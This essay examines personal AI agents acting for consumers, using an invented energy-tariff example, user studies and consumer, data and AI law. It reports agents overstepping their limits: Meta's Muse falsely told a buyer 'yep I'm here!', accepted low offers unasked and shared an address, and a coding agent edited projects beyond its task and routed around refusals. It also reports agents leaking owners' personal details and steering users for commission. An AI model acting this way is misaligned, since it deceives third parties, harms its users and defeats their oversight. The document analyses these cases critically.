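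The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that a person who presses a button before a system acts doesn't necessarily control it, because they may not know what the button will do. People can also control a system without pressing anything, if the system meets two conditions.

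The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, if Ana may soon move house, she has a reason to avoid a long contract, and her agent should act differently than if she were staying. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to know that others can rightly hold them responsible for it.

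Someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant. An agent that picks the tariff with the highest commission responds to human reasons, but those reasons belong to the agent's supplier. Ana is in control only if her own reasons can override the supplier's.

An accurate digital twin helps with tracking but doesn't guarantee it. If a twin correctly predicts that Ana accepts offers at eleven at night, an agent that acts on this prediction will do what she would have done, but not for a reason she would endorse. A twin that predicts her choices less accurately but includes her reasons for disliking large bills might give her more control.

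### Where control can fail although Ana approved

Suppose the agent moves Ana to a one-year fixed tariff with a £75 exit fee. She gave general approval when she set up the agent, then approved this particular tariff when it asked her.

When Ana gave the general permission, she was thinking of small monthly savings, but the setting also covered annual contracts. The permission didn't record why she gave it, so the agent can follow it and still act against her reasons. Ana is the obvious person to hold responsible for the agent's decisions, but she didn't understand how much the permission covered, and the designers, who did, knew nothing about her.

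The agent then searches the market and leaves out night-time tariffs, because Ana's profile wrongly rules them out. The error came from a model's incorrect inference from old data, and nobody decided to hide the best option from her.

Next, the agent has to choose. Last week Ana mentioned in a chat that she was looking at a flat in another town. If the agent doesn't connect this with the exit fee, it misses what should matter most this month. If a commission decides the choice, the supplier's managers could be held responsible, provided that somebody can find out that it did.

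At the confirmation step, the agent tells Ana that the new tariff costs £94 a month and asks whether to go ahead. She taps yes. She could have stopped the switch by tapping no, but the message didn't mention the exit fee, so she agreed only to the monthly price. The record of her tap also makes it look as if she understood the contract when she approved it.

Finally, the agent fills in the energy company's form, where a box for boiler insurance is already ticked. It leaves the box ticked because its task is to complete the switch. Ana approved the contract, but she now also has an insurance policy she didn't approve. The energy company can say that her agent submitted the form, and the agent's supplier can say that she gave the agent permission to act.

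A human helper could make all these mistakes. If Ana had asked her brother to deal with the tariff, he might have missed the exit fee too, but he could take responsibility and she could reasonably expect him to help pay. An agent can produce an explanation and an apology, but it can't pay, so a person or a company has to take responsibility for its mistakes and cover the cost.

### What an agent may do and when it has to ask

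Requiring an agent to ask before acting limits its independence but not its authority, meaning what it may do. Limiting its authority can sometimes protect a person better.

Suppose one in ten of the tariff switches an agent picks is bad. Under one rule, the agent may sign any contract but must ask Ana first. If a bad contract costs her £300 and she fails to spot 40% of the bad ones, her expected loss per switch is 0.1 × 0.4 × £300, or £12. Under another rule, the agent never asks but may choose only tariffs she can leave at any time. If a bad one costs her perhaps £20 before she sees the bill, her expected loss is 0.1 × £20, or £2. The agent that never asks does less damage, but it also misses good deals that require a year's commitment.

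Neither setting specifies what the person wanted the agent to do with its authority. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use generic coding agents. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but the agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but its task didn't include.

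After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Ana could have the same problem if she turns down a one-year fixed tariff because she doesn't want to commit for that long. An agent that interprets this as a refusal of only that tariff may sign her up for another of the same length.

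### The keyboard sale

Muse gave out the YouTuber Matt Robb's home address during a Facebook Marketplace sale in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) gives the buyer's side, drawing on the Guardian. The buyer, Usman, asked whether a keyboard was still for sale, agreed a price and received an address in Toronto. He arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. The reply was "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out. He gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later he received an apology from someone who had supposedly been "tied up". Robb had written none of these messages and knew nothing about the sale.

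Robb first said he had never approved any of it. He later went through the records with Meta's team, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. He had entered his address in a message template himself, and the "allow always" setting he had chosen let Muse send it to every buyer.

The choice between "allow one time" and "allow always" mainly determined how independently Muse could act. Either option let it send the message. Meta says that Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages, but Robb's single click on "allow always" let it message every future buyer without asking him again. Together, the messages amounted to an agreed sale, which he hadn't had in mind. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes this as a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action.

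The case shows how hard it can be to say who acted. Muse wrote the messages, but they went out from Robb's account in the first person. Robb had also only partly authorised them. He had agreed to messages that contained his address, but not to a low price or a claim that he was at home.

The other party sees none of this. Usman thought he was talking to Robb, so he assumed that "I'm here" came from someone who knew his own location. Muse had no way to check whether the claim was true. It later told Robb that it should probably stop making such claims when it couldn't verify them, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Robb suggested labeling automatic messages "Sent By Muse". Similarly, an energy company may not know that Ana's agent filled in the form it receives, and it can't see the limits she set.

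Liability is perhaps the least settled issue. Usman lost an evening and left Robb a bad review. Meta said it had found no breach of the applicable privacy rules, and Robb said the company had promised to explain the permission more clearly. If a lot of money had been at stake, Robb could have argued that the setting was misleading, and Meta could have replied that he chose it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "responsibility vacuum", in which users, developers and the companies that deploy an agent do not reliably take responsibility for the consequences. The law assigns some duties, which a later section covers.

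The tracing condition is also hard to apply here. Robb could answer for the messages but hadn't understood the setting. Meta's designers presumably understood it and could expect complaints, so they satisfy the condition on a lenient reading. But then almost every commercial agent would satisfy it, because every product has designers. A stricter reading would require someone who understands what the agent will do in a case like this and can stop or correct it, and nobody met that requirement while Usman was waiting outside.

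### When people want to be asked

People don't always insist on having the final say. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) ran three experiments in which people rated whether they would rather have a generic algorithm or a human expert make a decision for them, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The researchers randomly varied how good a result each would deliver and whether the participant could veto its decision.

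In two experiments, the decision was how to invest money, with an expected profit of 3% or 21%. The money was imaginary in the first and a real £1 in the other. In the remaining experiment, participants imagined that a dating service would pick someone for them with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows how far each advantage moved people towards the algorithm.

| Decision | Participants | Better result | Final say |
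|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Investment of a real £1 | 210 | 2.0 points | No significant effect |
| Imagined date | 210 | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

(The paper's abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but these samples add up to 631.)

If Ana cares only about the cost of her tariff, she may happily give up the final say for a lower bill. But a profit of 21% instead of 3% is a large advantage, and £1 is a small sum to lose control of. Participants also had no reason to suspect that the algorithm was working for someone else. A veto matters much more when the agent might not deliver the promised result or earns a commission.

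Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, looked at a wider range of tasks. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on a study computer that contained invented documents. The agent wasn't personalised. It found a payment deadline, compared internships, planned a schedule, checked an assignment before submission, and wrote and sent an email to a professor.

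After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The email scored 4.65, while the other tasks scored between 2.40 and 2.85. Trust was also lowest for the email, at 3.10, against at least 3.80 for the others. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, even though the task was to draft and send one. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

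Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people regret that an agent acted even when it did the job well. The evidence that the agent did the job well is weaker, because the email also got the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others). Some students may just have disliked what the agent wrote.

Students wanted the agent to ask them before it sent an email, which would reach another person and couldn't be taken back. They were content for it to tell them which version of a graded assignment to submit, even though the stakes were high, since they could check its answer before doing anything. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the study can't show which difference mattered most, but signing a contract with an energy company is much more like sending the email.

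Only one of these studies of users' reactions, *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave participants' own information to the agent. In it, 450 Americans let an agent speak for them in a text chat, either a weekly work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Other AI systems played the colleagues and relatives. Beforehand, each participant supplied three facts that the conversation called for and three that they didn't want the others to know, such as a difficulty at work.

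The experiment tested every combination of three levels of personalisation and three levels of independence, with 50 people in each of the nine groups. The agent had all six facts, only the three harmless ones, or none. It asked for approval before sending every message, sent every message without asking, or asked only when a separate model flagged a message as sensitive.

Among people who approved every message, privacy concern was 1.4 points lower on a seven-point scale when the agent lacked the private facts than when it had all six. Willingness to use the agent was 1.1 points higher. When the agent had all six facts, having it ask for approval only on flagged messages, rather than on every message, lowered concern by 0.8 points and raised trust by 0.5. Letting it act fully independently made no significant difference.

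However, asking only about flagged messages may not always reassure people. The published estimates imply that it raised concern by about a point when the agent had no personal facts. Perhaps hearing that an agent will watch for sensitive information makes people wonder what information it has about them.

People's sense of control is also a poor guide to how much control they actually have. When the agent had all six facts and sent everything itself, 42% of people still felt in control, even though they could only watch.

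### Whether being asked helps

In the groups where the agent had all six facts, it revealed at least one private fact about every participant. Of these 150 people, 56 (37%) didn't notice, although they had listed the facts minutes earlier.

Even when people had to approve every message, only 31 of 50 noticed a leak, and 30 of them removed at least one private detail. When the agent asked only about flagged messages, 34 of 50 noticed a leak, and 28 of them removed something. The difference of three people in noticing leaks could easily be due to chance, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking selectively helps people spot them. They also replaced 11 participants for whom the flagging model missed leaks and never gave a correct warning, so selective asking may do worse in practice.

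The case for it rests on a simple calculation:

chance of catching a bad action = chance that the agent asks × chance that the person notices

An agent that asks about everything makes the first factor 1 but may cause the person to pay less attention. Suppose Ana would notice 30% of the problems if her agent asked constantly and 80% if it asked rarely. Asking rarely is then better as long as the agent asks about more than 37.5% of the bad actions (0.3 ÷ 0.8). The experiment couldn't test this properly because each agent produced only five messages, too few for anyone to get tired of them.

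Practitioners get tired of permission requests. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, practitioners may be less careful than they said.

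Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. They cite stronger evidence from an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. In most cases where the agent went too far, a person had explicitly approved the action.

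They warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people also approve things when they are tired or in a hurry. A digital twin that learns from these approvals can get a person's preferences wrong and leave them with less control. If Ana taps yes to annual contracts twelve times without reading them, her agent may conclude that she likes them and doesn't need to be told about the next one.

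In the same survey, 59% of those who answered said they would never let an agent access email or other personal information, and 62% would never give it sensitive data. They were thinking of agents that write code, but a personal agent like Muse or Dots can do little of what its maker advertises without some access of this kind.

Even an attentive supervisor can miss things that the agent didn't look at. Tang and colleagues tested this with 16 websites, each containing one dark pattern, which is an interface design that manipulates users, such as a harmful option that is already ticked. In the study, 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent Operator doing the other eight, and they could reject what it did. Operator was a generic agent working with an invented person's details.

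Supervised people avoided more manipulations than unsupervised people on 10 of the websites, did equally well on four and worse on two. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its results don't support that. The table shows the five manipulations that caused supervisors the most trouble. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so small differences mean little.

| Manipulation | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
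|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided the other 11 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about exactly these five. It asked in the right places, but it left the decision to people who often didn't see the problem either. The supervised figures may also overstate how well human oversight works, because rejecting a recording is easier than abandoning a purchase you want to make.

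Supervisors tended to look only at what the agent was doing, and several focused on the product it had chosen and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why Operator had made a choice. If Ana supervised her agent this way, she might check the tariff on the screen carefully and never wonder which tariffs were missing. She might check even less if she had helped design her twin, given how much the participants in Fell's energy study trusted theirs.

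The agents had a different weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data but left it ticked because the task didn't require them to change it. Both models are more than a year old, so current agents may well untick the box. People's tendency to look where the agent looks will probably change more slowly.

### What an acting agent reveals about its owner

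An agent that deals with other people and companies also gives them information about its owner. The largest study of this, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Owners can link their agents to their own Twitter/X accounts, so the study could compare posts by 10,659 agents with their owners' tweets.

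According to a summary by the marketing trade site PPC Land, researchers measured 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style, and found that agents resembled their owners on 37 of them. The similarities were weak. The strongest correlation was 0.174, for the share of capital letters. For comparison, the researchers cite estimates that one person's writing style on two platforms correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15.

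Some owners may have told their agents to write like them. But about half of the agents had no public description written by the owner, and 33 of the 37 similarities remained among these agents. Owners could still have put instructions in private configuration files, which the researchers couldn't see. Luo and colleagues think it more likely that agents pick up their owners' habits over time by working with the owners' messages and files.

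The agents also disclosed personal information about their owners, which an AI classifier found in 14% of 44,588 posts. Most of these posts mentioned the owner's occupation, 27.2% a location, 12.2% finances and 2.4% health. Of the agents, 34.6% disclosed something at least once. One described its owner's routine at 06:25 each morning, including checking the weather for the children. When people checked a sample of the classifier's findings, about 12% were wrong.

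Agents were only 1.3 percentage points more likely to disclose something about their owners for each standard deviation of similarity to them. Moltbook also attracts early adopters interested in AI and cryptocurrency, who let their agents chat in public. An agent that only buys electricity would have fewer occasions to mention its owner's morning routine.

An agent can reveal information about its user without stating it. If someone asks an agent to suggest restaurants and it picks only vegetarian ones, that choice is evidence about its user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that draws such conclusions from an agent's responses to ordinary requests, without access to the agent's memory.

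The researchers scored the system with F1, which is high only if the system finds most of the facts and most of its claims are right. Across four benchmarks, it scored 0.619 out of 1, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven earlier methods. On three commercial memory services filled with invented histories, it found half of the facts, and half of its claims were correct. The researchers tested only facts that the services had definitely stored, so the results don't show how often a real person's details would leak.

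Filtering the agent's answers left much of the information recoverable, while stronger restrictions also made the agent less useful. Some conflict between privacy and usefulness is unavoidable, because an agent whose choices revealed nothing about Ana would have to make the same choices for everybody.

### How the other side could use it

Suppose an energy company's sales system deals directly with Ana's agent. She would pay up to £90 a year extra for a fixed price, but the company knows only that her limit is between £0 and £160. It can quote £80 extra, then quote more if the agent accepts or less if it refuses. Each answer halves the range, so after five quotes the company knows her limit to within £5. If it would otherwise have charged her £40 extra, it can now charge £90, so she pays £50 a year more.

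This only works if the agent answers consistently and the company can make several offers without being bound by them. Real negotiations are messier, but an agent with predictable habits makes them easier for the other side. Robb said that Muse accepted lowball offers without asking him. A buyer who noticed that could have offered even less for the next item.

The company could also use what it inferred to choose its arguments. If Ana's agent keeps asking about protection from high winter bills, the company can build its sales pitch around last January. The experiment with investors suggests that such details can make an argument more effective. The company would then have begun to build a shadow twin of Ana from the behaviour of the agent meant to represent her.

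Competition gives Ana some protection, because a rival that doesn't know her limit may still offer the fixed price for £40 extra. A company could also use the same information to leave out things she doesn't want, such as a loyalty scheme. But Ana would find it hard to tell whether a company had used the information to help her or to charge her the most she would pay, because her agent sees all the quotes and she may see only the one it accepts.

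## Safeguards in design and in law

Ana can't object to quotes she never sees, so she depends on how the supplier built her agent and on the rules the supplier must follow. Design safeguards can apply to the agent's model of her, the advice she receives, what the agent does in her name, and how its effects are measured. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards directly, and the law supports some much better than others.

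### A profile the user can correct

If Ana can read her profile and sees that it wrongly rules out night-time tariffs, she can delete that line before it costs her money. Bonagiri and colleagues want people to have the right to restrict and retire a model, and also to object that it doesn't represent them without having to give technical proof that it is wrong.

Little research has tested whether editing a profile helps. In the closest study, Fell's on energy, people corrected their agents' descriptions of them and then trusted the agents, which still answered many new questions differently from the people themselves. But everyone in the study could edit their agent's description, so the agents might have done even worse without the corrections. A better test would give a random half of users an editable profile, then compare each agent's choices with what its user chooses unaided.

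Deleting a fact can make a profile worse. Suppose Ana removes the note that a car repair left her short of money. If the agent has already concluded that she prefers cheap tariffs, that conclusion remains without the fact that explained it. To prevent this, the agent would have to link each conclusion to its evidence and reconsider it when that evidence is deleted. Some models store what they have learned as numbers, so Ana has no sentence to read or correct.

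The evidence is better for limiting when the agent sees the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile made them agree more often when they shouldn't, and Zhang and colleagues found that people worried less about privacy when an agent didn't have their private information. But an agent without Ana's meter readings can't compare tariffs properly.

Bonagiri and colleagues also propose separate permissions for collecting data, modelling a person, running simulations, intervening, acting by proxy, sharing with third parties and later uses. Ana could then let her agent model her preferences and switch her tariff, but forbid the supplier to test sales messages on her twin. Nobody seems to have tested this on users of personal agents. Few of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues read permission requests carefully, so users may approve all seven requests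 without much thought. Keeping simulation and persuasion off until Ana turned them on would probably work better.

### Disclosing aims, payments and personal data

An agent could tell Ana what its supplier designed it to maximise, who pays the supplier, and which facts about her shaped the advice. Rahman and colleagues recommend making an AI's goals and its use of personal information visible. But the investors in their experiment noticed the personal details and still moved towards the AI's ranking. The researchers also cite earlier work in which tailored messages outperformed untailored ones even when people knew about the tailoring. In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not reliably change what people chose.

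This may be because a disclosure gives people a reason to be suspicious but no way to act on that suspicion. If the agent tells Ana that it mentioned last January's bill because she hates large bills, the bill is still real and relevant. She doesn't know what she would have chosen if the agent hadn't mentioned it.

A more useful notice would name the alternative: "Another fixed tariff costs £60 less a year and pays us nothing." Ana could act on that without working out how the commission had affected the advice. The book labels identified sponsored titles but not other titles that might suit shoppers better, so their failure doesn't show that this kind of notice would fail.

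### Narrow permissions and readable logs

Shortly before Muse reached Britain, an AI agent bought nine pizzas in a test environment run by the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports that the agent never received the customer's account details. The agent paid under a mandate agreed with the bank that limited how much it could spend per transaction and per month. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no such limit built in.

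A spending cap still works when the agent is confused or someone has tricked it. But one pizza order shows only that the mechanism functions, and a cap on payments would do little for Ana. A £100 monthly limit allows a £94 monthly tariff, which commits her to £1,128 over a year. She would also need limits on contract length and exit fees, which a payment mandate doesn't cover.

The energy company could check those limits if the agent had to prove what Ana had authorised. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, proposes short-lived digital credentials that show who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the agent may do. Agents now usually use the user's own credentials, so the company can't distinguish the agent from the user or tell when it exceeds its instructions. But if the new credential stated Ana's maximum price, the company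 would also learn how much it could charge her. The credential should confirm only whether a particular contract is allowed, and the company shouldn't be able to find her limit by trying one price after another.

Ana should also be able to withdraw permission at any time, although withdrawing it can't undo a contract the agent has already signed. British consumers can usually cancel a contract made online within 14 days, so an agent that switches her to a new contract overnight should tell her the next morning and include the exit date and any fees.

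Logs help people work out what happened. In the keyboard sale, Matt Robb learned from Meta's records that he had entered his address himself. MacCleery (2026), in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, wants agents to log every action in language that their owners can read. A list of actions would leave out the tariffs that Ana's agent rejected, so her log would also have to include those tariffs and the commission on each. That would make it another detailed record of her life, which is why Bonagiri and colleagues want strict limits on who can see such logs.

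### Measuring decisions as well as satisfaction

A supplier that monitors only user ratings can miss its agent's influence. For six of the eight ratings in their experiment, Rahman and colleagues could rule out an effect of the personal details larger than 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, though they chose that limit after collecting the data. People who received the personal details liked the AI slightly less, but this difference could be due to chance.

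A test that compares decisions with and without the profile would be better if it also varied the commission, because a profile can change decisions for good reasons. For example, it might reveal that a night-time tariff would save Ana money. The table gives invented results for the share of customers who end up on a tariff that costs £60 a year more than an otherwise identical one.

| | No commission | £80 commission on the dearer tariff |
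|---|---|---|
| Agent without profiles | 10% | 25% |
| Agent with profiles | 8% | 45% |

Without a commission, the profiles help slightly. The commission adds 15 percentage points when the agent has no profiles and 37 points when it does, so the profiles add 22 points to the commission's effect. Customers might be equally satisfied in all four groups.

Such a test needs about 3,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 33%. A supplier with millions of users could easily run one, but it has little reason to publish an unflattering result, and outsiders can't run the test without its help.

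### British consumer law and the commission

Ana pays in pounds, so British law is the first to consider. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans businesses from misleading consumers, leaving out important information or putting undue pressure on them, if this is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Ana doesn't have to show that anyone manipulated her or that the harm was serious, so a loss of £60 could be enough.

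Whether the supplier broke the law by leaving out the cheaper tariff probably depends on what it had promised. If it advertised an agent that finds the best deal for each customer, the omission looks misleading. It would have a better defence if it had told customers clearly that the agent only offered deals from its partners. A line about commission at the bottom of the screen may not help much if most people would overlook it.

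The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces this law, published *Agentic AI and consumers* in March 2026. The report warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", and that an agent is likely to break existing law if it steers people in ways that harm their economic interests. Its example is an agent that looks for better deals on utilities, insurance and broadband, and switches providers. The risks include hidden incentives and switches that don't reflect the customer's preferences.

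The safeguards it suggests include disclosing incentives, confirming high-risk actions, keeping audit logs and making clear who is liable if the agent exceeds its instructions. These are illustrations, but the law behind them is enforceable. *Free agent?*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, notes that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, whether a person or an AI agent misled the customer. The weakest suggestion is to monitor performance through feedback and complaints, because Ana wouldn't complain about a tariff she didn't know existed.

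The launch of Muse in November was an early test of this approach. The CMA (2026) expects suppliers to explain what different levels of access and independence mean for users, and to make both easy to control. After talks with the CMA, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. According to Media Drum World, the terms now require Meta to use reasonable skill and care, but also state that the agent may not complete actions as intended. Meta declined the FCA's suggestion of a joint test before the launch.

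The Information Commission's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has secured a voluntary monitoring scheme with Meta, according to its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The ICO's detailed guidance on AI agents is due in spring 2027, by which time millions of people may already have set their agents' permissions. Suppliers can also widen an agent's access in an update. Regulators therefore expect firms to assess later changes to a product as well as the launch version, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

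British regulators have also asked businesses to consider how they disclose commercial interests behind an agent's recommendations. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), another law firm's summary, mentions a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. People may therefore be least careful when an agent compares prices, which is when it can leave out the best tariff.

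### The EU's ban on manipulation

If Ana lived in Dublin, the EU's AI Act of 2024 would also apply. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

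Leaving out the cheaper tariff could count as deceptive, and Ana would have chosen differently if she had seen it. But a loss of €60 a year is unlikely to count as significant harm to her. The supplier could also point to the Act's preamble, which accepts common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws. A regulator might reply that the ban covers harm to groups, and that the same steering would cost a million households €60 million a year. Whether many small losses add up to significant harm under the Act is uncertain.

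A related ban, with the same threshold of significant harm, covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Being tired late at night isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, and one expensive car repair probably doesn't count as a specific economic situation.

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) criticise protection based on lists of groups. They argue that the same person can be robust in one conversation and vulnerable in the next, and would keep group membership as one indicator among several. They write about AI that offers emotional support, but their argument fits Ana well. Under a rule based on situations, however, the agent would have to infer that Ana is tired in order to protect her, and it could use the same inference to sell to her. Xu and colleagues would therefore let such an assessment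 expire when the situation ends, so that it never becomes part of a lasting profile.

### Data protection and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which Britain has kept in an amended form, applies as soon as a company starts to build the profile. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their preferences, behaviour or economic situation. The company must have a lawful basis for profiling, tell people about it and keep the data accurate, and it can't freely reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Ana could demand a copy of her data, correct errors, and stop the supplier from profiling her for direct marketing. If the supplier had collected meter readings to compare tariffs, it might also have to justify using them to choose a sales message.

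Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An overnight switch has a legal effect because it creates a contract. But the article allows such decisions with explicit consent, and the permission Ana gave during set-up might qualify. Even then, she could ask for a human review. If she taps yes to a recommendation, the final decision is hers and Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even though the agent chose everything she saw.

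Laws on automated decisions are an awkward fit for AI agents because legislators had in mind organisations that make decisions about people, such as banks refusing loans, whereas an agent decides on its user's behalf. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions, provided that people can find out about them, challenge them and obtain human intervention.

### Proposed EU rules and the position in the United States

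The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices, which already prohibits misleading omissions whether or not they cause significant harm. It would also add rules for agents that conclude contracts.

Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a business would have to let people choose, when they first use such an agent, whether to confirm every contract, accept whatever the agent selects, or confirm only certain types, based on criteria such as a maximum price. They could change this choice at any time. Ana could let her agent switch her to any tariff below a certain price and require it to ask about the rest. But if the agent leaves out the cheapest tariff, she will confirm the wrong contract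 as readily as the right one.

The proposal would also ban deceptive designs such as pre-ticked boxes, like the one that led Ana to buy boiler insurance. Under a companion proposal, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package*. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, still have to take positions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect people well when AI agents are involved.

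The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI agents when Genasci Smith and colleagues published their brief in August 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing connections that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation. These rules should in theory cover a commission on Ana's tariff, but it is unclear how the FTC would enforce them against agents. Its AI cases in 2024 were mostly about exaggerated advertising. Its test for unfairness may suit Ana's case better than the EU's ban on manipulation, because the FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

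Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August, would require agent providers to register with the FTC and prohibit agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect.

### Whether the rules act too late

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that laws like these often apply too late, because harm can begin as soon as someone trusts a model's inference about a person. In their example, the clinic's model predicts that Diego will resist treatment, so his therapist starts to see him that way. No automated system has made a decision about him, and the therapist remains formally in charge, but Diego's objections already carry less weight. In Ana's case, harm can begin when the agent accepts that she would never want a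 night-time tariff, long before it recommends or signs anything.

But general law already covers much of this. The GDPR applies to the profile before anyone acts on it, and a wrong claim about Ana may breach the duty to keep data accurate. If an energy company builds a shadow twin of her from purchased data, it generally has to tell her within a month. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This is close to what Bonagiri and colleagues want, because the law then applies to the prediction as well as the lender's refusal. Consumer law also covers the missing tariff, at least when the omission is likely to affect what Ana buys.

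Bonagiri and colleagues accept that data rights matter, but argue that these rights don't give people control over how others model them. Their argument is most convincing when the model is accurate. If the profile correctly records that Ana says yes when she is tired, she has no error to correct, and the record harms her only when somebody uses it against her. She also can't object to a shadow twin if the company ignores its duty to tell her about it. Consumer law doesn't help Diego because he isn't buying anything.

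For a consumer like Ana, the larger gap seems to be in detection and enforcement, because rules exist but nobody may notice when the agent breaks them. The case for new rules is stronger for clinics and employers. Bonagiri and colleagues want independent review of high-risk simulations, and documents that list the mental traits a system claims to model, the evidence for those claims and the prohibited uses. They would limit these duties to high-risk systems, since applying them to every guess an agent makes would be unworkable. High-risk systems include those with a lot of authority or independence, so Ana's agent would probably qualify.

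### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers have to put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and Genasci Smith and colleagues want a similar duty of loyalty for companies that develop or run AI agents. They argue that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and alternatives to choose from. The duty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay compensation. Legislators would have to create it, since courts are unlikely to extend existing agency law this far.

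The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could affect an agent's decisions, and could not steer users towards partners in ways that materially undermine their interests. They would need informed consent to use data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and explicit approval for certain high-stakes actions. Recommending the more expensive tariff to Ana for the sake of £80 would probably breach the ban on steering, even with a prominent notice about the commission. But Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so the rules might not cover her energy agent at first.

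Loyalty is hard to define when the user's preferences are uncertain. An agent could faithfully follow a profile that is wrong about Ana, or one that describes her preferences before she changed her mind. A narrower duty, to make the same recommendation the agent would make if nobody paid a commission, would be easier to check. An inspector could run the agent with and without the commission and compare the recommendations. An agent that passed could still give bad advice, but the conflict of interest would not be the cause.

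Enforcement can't depend on Ana, who doesn't know she lost £60 and wouldn't go to court over it. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that private lawsuits would not be enough and also want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC. Steering may not appear in those reports either, unless someone compares decisions in the way described above.

### Who would pay for a loyal agent

Suppose Ana switches once a year and her supplier gives up its £80 commission. It would have to charge her about £6.70 a month to earn the same. She would avoid the £60 that steering costs her but pay £80 in fees, so she would be £20 worse off. She might sensibly prefer the disloyal agent even if she knew everything about it.

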